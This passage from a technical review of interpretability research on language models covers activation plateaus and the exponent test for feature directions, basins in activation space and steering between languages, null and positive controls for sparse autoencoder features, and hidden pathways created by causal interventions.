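where the fᵢ are the directions to which the network responds, the wᵢ are their sensitivities, and F is some function of the sum. The exponent p determines how mixtures behave. A rotation by θ towards u(φ) moves the activation by |a| sin θ cos φ along the first direction and by |a| sin θ sin φ along the second. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed level. If the two directions break it at θ₁ and θ₂ on their own, a mixture breaks it at the angle θ that satisfies

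(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

For two equally sensitive directions, θ₁ = θ₂. In an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, so the equation becomes

2 × [sin θ / (√2 sin θ₁)]^p = 1,

sin θ / sin θ₁ = √2 × 2^(−1/p) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This factor is the sine of the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau, divided by the sine of the angle at which each direction does so alone. With p = 2 the factor is 1, so mixing makes no difference. With p = 2.4 it is about 1.06. As p grows without limit, it approaches √2, because each direction then has its own threshold and the mixture has to reach one of them. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at 30°, 32° and 45° in these three cases.

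An exponent of 2 would also result if the later layers responded linearly. If J is the matrix that turns a small change v into a change in the output, the squared size of the output change is |Jv|², which is quadratic in v. A quadratic function can't favour more directions than there are dimensions, which superposition would require it to do. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions from the first section, the sum of the squared readings (dᵢ · v)² is 2.5 for every v of length 1, so no feature stands out. An exponent above 2 removes this limit, but the features still may not stand out. In the same pentagon, the sum of the fourth powers of the readings is also the same in every direction, at 1.875.

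### What the exponents show

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate features with three kinds of control. Their contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These 33 directions cover 14 concepts, such as wealth and tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO directions are found by searching for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. The SAE directions belong to the 33 most active features of a public SAE.

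One control is the principal components, the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. The most demanding control is random differences, which the researchers computed in the same way as the contrastive directions but from unrelated prompts. These differences have a realistic covariance but no shared concept.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture, from the mean p |
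|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 1% |

The effect is small, but it is consistent for the contrastive directions. It held in five other models, in later layers, with other readouts and thresholds, and on English, Chinese and computer code. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. The result for MELBO is less certain because its interval nearly reaches 2. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

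No one knows Gemma's true features, so the researchers also tested toy networks whose features they knew. Each network had to remove noise from an input with two active features, using 1,024 neurons for 4,096 to 16,384 features. For true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, so an even mixture has to go 12% to 15% further than a single feature to leave the plateau. In one network, the plateau ended at distances of 4.1 to 4.3 for two features, 4.7 for their even mixture and about 5.9 for random directions. When the tested directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

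This suggests that the exponents in language models may be low because the candidates are only approximately right. But the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers don't rely much on its exact values. A value of 2.3 could equally come from perfectly identified features in a network that favours them only slightly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature, though these experiments were preliminary and they give no details.

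If a real feature must have an exponent above 2, the test can at least reject candidates. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes applying it to J-lens directions, which come from Anthropic research, in the model Qwen3.6-27B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that these directions are probably not aligned with the model's features. Their conclusion depends on that requirement holding for all real features, and the evidence for it comes from the toy network and from candidates such as the contrastive directions.

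*In search of natural features* is more optimistic and describes the exponents as some of the first really strong evidence that SAE features reflect the model's computation and not just its data. This conclusion seems premature for SAE features in general, since the test covered only the most active features in one layer of one model.

### Basins and barriers

The experiments so far follow a rotation from a real activation until the plateau breaks. Finlayson and colleagues instead follow whole circles through activation space. They pass every point a(θ) on a circle through one or more layers, which gives a closed curve η(θ), and measure two properties of it:

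norm growth = |η(θ)| / |a(θ)|,

speed = |dη/dθ|.

The norm growth measures how much the layers lengthen an activation. The speed measures how far the output moves for a small change in angle. Where the speed is lower than in the surrounding region, the layers draw neighbouring activations together relative to the rest of the circle. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region a basin. A stretch of high speed between two basins is a barrier.

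They compared real activations with several kinds of artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as real ones. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different real activation. In many layers, real activations grew moderately in length, while Gaussian and shuffled ones grew less or even shrank. A layer can shrink a vector only by adding another that points partly against it, which would rarely happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

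On circles through two activations, two real activations usually had a barrier between them, while two artificial ones tended to share a basin. The speed at a single activation did not separate real from artificial ones, since both lay in basins. The table shows how well each property separates the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

| Property | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
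|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth against Gaussian, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth against Gaussian, worst layer listed | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Height of barrier against Gaussian | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Height of barrier against shuffled | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Choosing the best layer makes the norm-growth test look better than it is. In Qwen's last layer, the test does no better than chance. The barrier scores are more convincing because they come from 128 new pairs of real activations.

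The basins Finlayson and colleagues found around artificial activations may be compatible with Heimersheim and Mendel's finding of no plateaus there. Heimersheim and Mendel ran an activation through nearly all of GPT-2 small, while Finlayson and colleagues looked at single layers or short blocks of layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus sharpen with every layer, so a weak basin over a few layers plausibly need not produce a visible plateau at the output.

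Finlayson and colleagues also followed artificial activations through more layers. The rate at which their norms grew gradually approached that of real activations, which suggests that the layers move them towards regions where real ones lie. Some also ended up at positions on the circle typical of real activations. This is the most direct sign of correction in these experiments, although a return to normal growth rates doesn't show that the network has recovered any particular information.

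### Steering from one basin to another

Basins could explain why steering works at some strengths and not others. A weak push leaves the activation in its original basin, a suitable one carries it over the barrier, and an excessive one overshoots the target. Finlayson and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, using the English-to-Chinese steering described earlier and adding a direction for Greek. On maps of the two directions, activations from English, Chinese and Greek articles lay in three separate basins. The English basin was by far the largest, perhaps because English dominated the training data. Along the line from English to Chinese, the model's top prediction changed from English to Chinese as the activation moved from one basin to the other.

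In this picture, a steering response can level off because the activation has reached the target basin, which is different from saturation at extreme strengths. Rotating the activation helps to tell the two apart because its length never grows. If the response is flat at a moderate angle and changes again at a larger one, the flat stretch is probably another basin.

The adaptive method chooses a strength for each token by searching along the steering direction for the point of lowest speed in another basin, and moves the activation there. If it finds a second basin only in the opposite direction, it leaves the activation unchanged, because in that case the output is often already Chinese. In the rare cases with no second basin, it uses the best fixed strength.

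The gain over that fixed strength was modest. On general web text, clearly non-Chinese predictions fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. Finlayson and colleagues correctly describe this as a 19% reduction, but that sounds larger than 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the best strength for each token in hindsight would have reduced the figure to 3.9%, so the method achieved 37% of the possible improvement. On Wikipedia articles, the source of the text used to tune the fixed strength, it achieved only 9%.

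The result shows that the speed along the path contains useful information about how far to push. They also take it as evidence that basins play an active part in the computation, but any method that adapts the strength to each token might beat a fixed strength. A more demanding comparison would be with setting every activation's component along the steering direction to its average value in Chinese text, which also adapts the strength to each token but doesn't use basins.

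### Error correction and general robustness

Plateaus fit the theory that networks correct interference between features in superposition, but they would also make sense without superposition. Slightly different wordings of a sentence produce slightly different activations, and a model that predicts well has to treat most of them alike. Training never rewards the same consistency around activations that no text produces. This would explain why plateaus surround real activations but not artificial ones, and why they become sharper with training.

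Sensitive directions don't establish whether the network removes noise either. In both cases, if later layers read information along certain directions, changes along those directions will have large effects, and most random changes will miss them.

The exponents are harder to explain by general robustness alone. If the network responded linearly, only more strongly to some directions than to others, p would be 2. A value above 2 means the response depends on how the change is distributed over directions, and the random differences suggest that this dependence is related to concepts. Thresholds for individual features would produce the effect.

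Basins might also produce it. If moving towards French text and moving towards Python code lead to different basins, an activation moved in a direction halfway between the two may have to go further before it enters either basin.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect learned robustness, perhaps in the form of broad basins. They also consider that real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the layers may push nearby points back towards it. This kind of correction would have no fixed feature directions. In either case, the difference in p between the candidates and the controls would remain, and would still show that the network treats the candidate directions specially.

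In the simplest version of error correction, every feature has its own threshold, so any reasonable sum of features should be as well protected as a real activation. But the sums of SAE features that Giglemiani and colleagues assembled were less well protected. Perhaps the SAE had not found the right features, or the combinations could never occur in text, but the result is easier to explain if real activations lie on a surface, because most sums of features would lie off it.

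*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* suggests another purpose for correction. Under its "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, one layer may propose several candidate features, and later layers filter out the inappropriate ones. A network could need this filtering even if its features did not interfere with each other.

The present evidence suggests that trained language models dampen small changes to their ordinary activations, and that they do so less along some meaningful directions than along mixtures of them. It is much less certain that the dampening serves to remove interference. Toy networks would allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can choose the number of features and dimensions. If error correction is the main cause, plateaus and high exponents should weaken in networks that have enough dimensions to give every feature its own and face no other noise, but they should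 largely remain if the cause is general robustness.

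## Null features and other controls

Removing almost anything from a network's activations changes the output a little, and adding enough of almost anything changes it a lot. If ablating a "coffee" feature raises a model's loss on sentences about coffee, the feature may represent coffee, but ablating an unrelated feature of similar strength might have raised the loss as much. To check, a researcher runs the same test on a null feature, which serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. Patients who take a placebo often improve too, so only improvement beyond theirs counts in favour of the drug.

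### From weak placebos to strict ones

A placebo rules out an explanation only if that explanation would apply to the placebo too. A placebo that shares more with the real feature can therefore rule out more explanations. The table lists common placebos roughly in order of strictness, except for the network with random weights, which is a placebo for a whole method of analysis.

| Placebo | What it shares with the real case | Explanation it can rule out |
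|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The length of the added vector | Any change of this size would have the effect |
| Random direction with the data's covariance | Also a tendency to point where activations vary most | Any change along well-used directions would have it |
| Feature with its coordinates shuffled | The same numbers in a different order | The size of the coordinates matters, not their arrangement |
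| Near-dead feature, which is almost never active | Its origin in the same SAE | Anything in the dictionary would pass |
| Matched control | Layer, frequency and strength of activity | Any equally active feature would have the effect |
| Network with random weights | Architecture and input data | The method gives this result even if the network has learned nothing |

A random direction is an especially weak control for ablation. Suppose a 768-dimensional activation vector has length 10. Its component along a random direction is typically about 10/√768 ≈ 0.36, so ablating that direction hardly changes the vector. Ablating a feature with a value of 4 changes it about eleven times as much. If only ablating the feature has an effect, the reason may be the size of the change. In steering, the experimenter can avoid this problem by adding both vectors at the same strength.

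Matching the covariance brings the placebo closer to the directions in which activations vary most. If activations in two dimensions have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, their average variance along a uniformly random direction is 5. If the experimenter instead draws a random vector with the data's covariance and rescales it to length 1, the average is 7. The variance of real activations differs far more between directions, which makes the difference larger.

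A shuffled feature usually points in an unrelated direction, so it may be no stricter a control than a random one. A near-dead feature is a poor comparison for ablation because there is nothing to remove on most tokens. Matched controls are the most useful when the claim is about a particular concept. If ablating the coffee feature raises the loss on coffee by 0.12, and ablating an equally active tennis feature raises it by 0.11, the experiment barely supports the label "coffee".

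Several experiments in earlier sections relied on controls, such as the random patches that Hesse and colleagues pasted into photographs, the random differences whose exponents stayed near 2, and the trials with no injection.

### Saliency maps and random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps (called importance maps in earlier sections) depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, progressively from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

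When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, maps of the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. However many layers they randomised, maps hardly changed for Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, or for Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The researchers also trained networks on randomly reassigned labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A method that explains how images relate to their labels should give very different maps for such a network than for one trained on the true labels, and the gradient and GradCAM did.

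Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar. But the signs of the credit changed, and with signs included the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so the input image remains visible even if the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced images that closely resembled some saliency maps. A person who judges a map by whether it outlines the object can easily mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

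Two follow-ups found that a method's result can depend on how the check is set up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation fell close to zero after randomising just the last layer, but that the outcome of the check depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. It used constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different, so it passed. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, almost any map will highlight that object, so it is hard to distinguish good methods from bad ones with the check.

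### SAE scores in untrained transformers

SAE features are often rated automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, which a model then uses to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are good, the description fits the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a good score also means that the network has learned something.

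The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several untrained versions of each. In some versions, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another version was the model before training. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its features. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, though random versions of the smallest model scored lower. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

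In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so that "coffee" had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores fell to about chance, even though a network with random weights could score well when each token kept the same vector. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the SAE can recognise individual tokens.

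A random layer doesn't prevent this. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of D are the features' directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The same features are active, but along new directions. Heap and colleagues also present evidence from toy networks that random layers with ReLUs may even make activations easier to split into sparse features. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

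The descriptions can hide how simple the resulting features are. In a version of Pythia-6.9B with random weights but trained token vectors, one feature's description was about nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs. In all three of its top examples, the feature was active only on the word "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, whereas in random ones it generally stayed lower. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a meaningful feature, since the features of the control with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy as well. But some features of the trained model combined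 a high entropy with a good score, which suggests that they responded to something shared by many different words.

Heap and colleagues' result shows that a good average score is weak evidence of learning, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks. They also mention earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random transformers, one with one-layer language models and another with chess. A random network is of little use for testing how a feature affects behaviour, because it already predicts text so badly that it has no ability for an ablation to damage.

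### Randomising the SAE instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions were fixed at random values while the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random and the decoder learned. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

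| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy at recognising a concept from one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Causal editing means swapping feature values to change one fact in the model's output while preserving others. For example, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages success at both.

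Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained one, and that the usual measures therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But the match in causal editing comes from the SAE whose decoder could move, which is a weak placebo because it could still learn a lot. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, including that of a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fixed decoder is a better placebo, and it did clearly worse than the trained one at editing.

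Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and in 21 of 30 on recognising concepts. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good. The results for recognising concepts are more worrying because, among tens of thousands of features, even with random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept a researcher chooses. A correlation found by searching a large dictionary is therefore not strong evidence for a label.

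The placebo's covariance mattered here too. The fixed decoder in the table used random directions with the data's covariance. With uniformly random directions, it explained only 0.430 of the variance, which would have made the trained SAE look better. The choice made almost no difference to causal editing (0.554 and 0.562).

### Acceptance rates

Suppose a researcher accepts a label for a feature whenever the feature passes some test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) proposes three rates for judging such a test:

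null acceptance rate = share of null features that pass,

positive acceptance rate = share of known genuine cases that pass,

consequence agreement rate = share of passing candidates, other than nulls, that an independent test also supports.

The null acceptance rate is not enough to judge a test by itself, because a test that rejects every feature has a perfect rate of zero. The positive acceptance rate identifies such a test, since it would also be zero. The consequence agreement rate addresses cases where a feature passes for a good reason but lacks the further property that its label implies.

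The paper applies this to SAE features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at two layers each. The label of a feature was the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active:

enrichment = P(token comes next, given that the feature is active) / P(token comes next).

If "coffee" comes next 0.1% of the time in general and 2% of the time when the feature is active, its enrichment is 20. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4.

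The researchers first ran the test on 16 null features, four for each layer: a random direction, the most enriched feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, that same direction with noise added, and the SAE's least active feature that was not completely dead. None passed, so the null acceptance rate was zero. But the highest enrichment among the nulls was 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the features used to make the noisy versions. The paper acknowledges that this set of nulls "tests little".

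A limit on the enrichment ratio may explain why the nulls scored so low. If a feature is active on a share r of all tokens, its enrichment can't exceed 1/r, even if it is active before every occurrence of the word. A feature that is active on more than a quarter of tokens therefore can't reach 4. The real features came from an SAE that allows only 32 active features per token. For the random, shuffled and noisy directions, the researchers projected the activation onto each direction and set negative values to zero, so these directions can easily be active on most tokens. The nulls may have failed because they were active too often, in which case their failure is little evidence that the test can recognise a wrong label. A stricter null would have a threshold that makes it as rarely active as the real feature.

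### Testing enriched features by ablation

To measure consequence agreement, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features at each layer and ablated them one at a time by subtracting each feature's own contribution from the residual stream. If a feature's label is right, ablation should make its token harder to predict, and it should do so more than it harms other predictions. The score for feature f and concept C is

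S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE,

where ΔL_C is the rise in loss where C is the right answer, ΔL_¬C is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If the loss rises by 0.12 on the concept and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.04, then

S_f = (0.12 − 0.02) / 0.04 = 2.5.

This is above the threshold of 1.96, so the ablation supports the label. If the loss rose by 0.10 on other words, S_f would be only 0.5, because the damage there would be almost as large. The test also requires ΔL_C to be positive. Otherwise, a feature whose removal lowers the loss by 0.01 on the concept and by 0.11 elsewhere would also score 2.5, although the model predicts the concept better without it.

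S_f depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With a standard error of 0.06, the same loss rises would give an S_f of 1.67, which is below the threshold. An earlier version of the analysis used the ratio ΔL_C/ΔL_¬C, which avoids this dependence but becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero; one feature scored 1,644.

The researchers used separate texts for training the SAEs, labelling the features and testing the labels. As a result, 191 of the 600 features had too few occurrences of their token in the test texts. For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one of the labelling articles and never in the test texts. Another four features had no suitable matched control, which left 405.

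Each enriched feature had three matched controls from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top token. The researchers tested the controls on the enriched feature's token. Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
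|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The difference of 45 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58, and chance can't explain it. If ablating a feature affected its token no more than it affected other tokens, S_f would exceed 1.96 for about 2.5% of features, or about 10 of 405, but it did so for 183. The rate for the controls is so low partly because the researchers combined each feature's three controls by majority rule. With only one control per feature, the rate is 2%, about what chance alone would produce.

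Enrichment therefore contains information about what a feature does, but most of the enriched features failed the ablation test. Some may have failed because their labels were too narrow. A feature for hot drinks in general could have "coffee" as its most enriched next token, and ablating the feature might harm the prediction of "tea" as much as the prediction of "coffee".

Before their first run with matched controls, the researchers fixed the main comparison in writing and committed to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval included zero. But after seeing the result, they changed how they split the texts, the definition of a concept, the ablation, the standard error and the number of controls. They report both versions. The first run gave 46% for enriched features and 7% for controls, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the changes, although the exact figures might.

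### Activating a feature where it is silent

The researchers also tried the opposite of ablation, activating each feature where it is normally inactive and checking whether this helped the model predict the feature's token. It helped for 65% of the 405 features, including 162 of the 183 that ablation had supported and 100 of the 222 that it had not. In total, 70% of the features had support from at least one of the two interventions.

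The 100 features supported only by the activation test may have substitutes, like the inputs to the OR gate in the first section. But activation may also have raised the token's logit directly, without any later layer using the feature, which could also explain the Golden Gate Bridge result. The researchers had not planned the activation test in advance. It also had no matched controls, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 65% is specific to the features.

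### Positive controls and negative results

When ablation doesn't support a label, either the feature lacks the effect or the test missed it. To tell which, the experimenter needs a positive control, a case where the effect should be present. The researchers used the gradient of the concept token's logit with respect to the residual stream, the direction in which a small change affects that logit most. Ablating this direction should harm the prediction of that token more than other predictions.

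The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model but often failed in the larger one. At layer 8 of the larger model, ablating the gradient direction harmed the prediction of the token *less* than other predictions in 93% of cases. One possible reason is that ablation removes the activation's component along a direction whether it is positive or negative, and removing a negative component raises the token's logit.

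The test's sensitivity determines how much a negative result means. If it never supports a wrong label,

true share of features with the effect = share supported / sensitivity.

In the smaller model, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. How many of the negative results for enriched features are wrong depends on the test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 90%, about 44% of the enriched features have the effect, so among 100 of them, 60 would fail the test and about 4 of those would have the effect. If the sensitivity is 50%, the true share is 80%, and 40 of the 60 that fail would have the effect.

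The sensitivity for real features is probably lower than 90%. A gradient direction is an easy case, because the researchers chose it for its strong influence on the token and computed it on the same texts they used for the test. They also used the detection score to decide which layers had valid positive controls. The sensitivity in the larger model is unknown, so a failed ablation there is inconclusive. The positive results still count as evidence, since the matched controls almost never passed.

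Synthetic data can provide a positive control for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A researcher who finds no SAE feature for a rare concept therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

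### Designing a test with controls

Suppose a researcher thinks that an SAE feature represents coffee and wants to test this by ablation.

1. **Separate the texts.** The researcher finds the label on one set of documents and tests it on another, after checking that coffee comes up often enough in the test documents.
2. **Fix the test in advance.** Before seeing any test results, the researcher writes down the intervention, its strength, what to measure, the threshold, and which result would count against the label. This could be S_f above 1.96 with a positive ΔL_C.
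3. **Choose matched placebos.** These are features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly, but on other topics. The researcher ablates each of them in the same way and measures the loss on coffee.
4. **Add a positive control.** This should be a direction that is known to affect predictions about coffee, ideally no more strongly than the tested feature would. The researcher can weaken it step by step to find the smallest effect that the test detects.

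The number of placebos limits how strong a conclusion about a single feature can be. If k of N placebos score at least as high as the real feature, the probability of such a high rank by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1),

assuming that without a real effect the feature would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With three placebos, p can't be lower than 0.25, even if the feature beats them all. It takes 19 to reach 0.05. Three controls per feature were enough for *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* because it compared hundreds of features at once. Testing hundreds of features also produces some false positives, so a researcher who picks the best of them needs to test it again on new texts.

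| Tested feature | Matched placebos | Positive control | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | No effect | Effect | The label has support from this intervention |
| Effect | No effect | No effect | The label has support, but failures of other features remain inconclusive |
| Effect | Similar effect | Effect or no effect | The effect is not specific to the tested feature |
| No effect | No effect | Effect | An effect as strong as the positive control's is unlikely |
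| No effect | No effect | No effect | The test is inconclusive |

If the first run reveals a flaw in the test, the researcher can correct it, but should then report both results and repeat the corrected test on texts not used in the first run.

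## Effects that do not show what the model normally uses

If swapping a feature's value changes the output, and swapping equally active control features does not, the effect is real and specific to that feature. It can still mislead, because the swap may have changed the output through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary inputs, or because a different explanation may predict the same results.

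### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying part of an activation from one input to another often produces an unrealistic combination. Researchers often do this and assume that the result is realistic because both parts are real. Suppose the real activations for a class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from its centre. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that the same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In practice, adding the average difference between two classes, substituting SAE reconstructions and swapping values along learned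 directions all moved activations away from the natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it. If W contains the next layer's weights and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h doesn't change the result. The shift is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output when active.

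Grant and colleagues give an example with three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network predicts class A if their sum is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). An experimenter adds this difference to the class-B activations to turn them into class A.

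| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations now produce class A. The first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations, and the second through unit 1, as a natural class-A activation can. An experimenter who recorded only the outputs would count both as successes.

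One check is to list the ReLUs that the intervention switches on, which correctly identifies the bad case here. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused it. But that point is the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose own sum is 0, so this check would also reject the intervention that worked through unit 1.

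A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network still predicts class A from the first altered activation if a signal from elsewhere in the network is weak. At a strength of 0.8, the signal changes the prediction to a third class, although the same signal would not do this with a natural activation. Testing the intervention in many contexts makes these effects easier to find, but it is impossible to test every context.

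### Distance is a poor warning sign

To keep altered activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues use an extra training objective. It applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions to swap. Normally, DAS looks for directions along which copying a value from one input to another changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The added loss is

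½ |ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where ĥ is the altered activation and h* is the average of natural activations that have the feature values the swap was meant to produce.

On a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the directions with a version of this loss in place of the usual objective. The distance between the altered and natural distributions, measured by how far the points of one would have to move to match the other, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Swaps gave the predicted answer 99.7% of the time with the usual objective and 99.88% with the new one. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of the loss also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They caution that smaller distances lower the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out.

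Later evidence supports this caution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after text such as "The keys near the cabinet".

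Liu and Chen then tested whether the distance from an altered activation to the nearest natural one identified the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5. These misleading successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small changes to an activation alter the model's decision, whereas genuine successes often needed larger changes.

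Their own check looks at what happens after the intervention. For each MLP neuron in later layers, they record the range of values it takes in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while forcing these neurons to stay within their ranges:

hidden-pathway contribution = max(0, L − L′) / typical lead.

L is the chosen answer's lead in logits after the intervention, and L′ is its lead when the neurons are also restricted. If L is 3, L′ is −1 and the typical lead is 4, the contribution is 1, which means the abnormal activity added as much to the lead as an ordinary prompt would.

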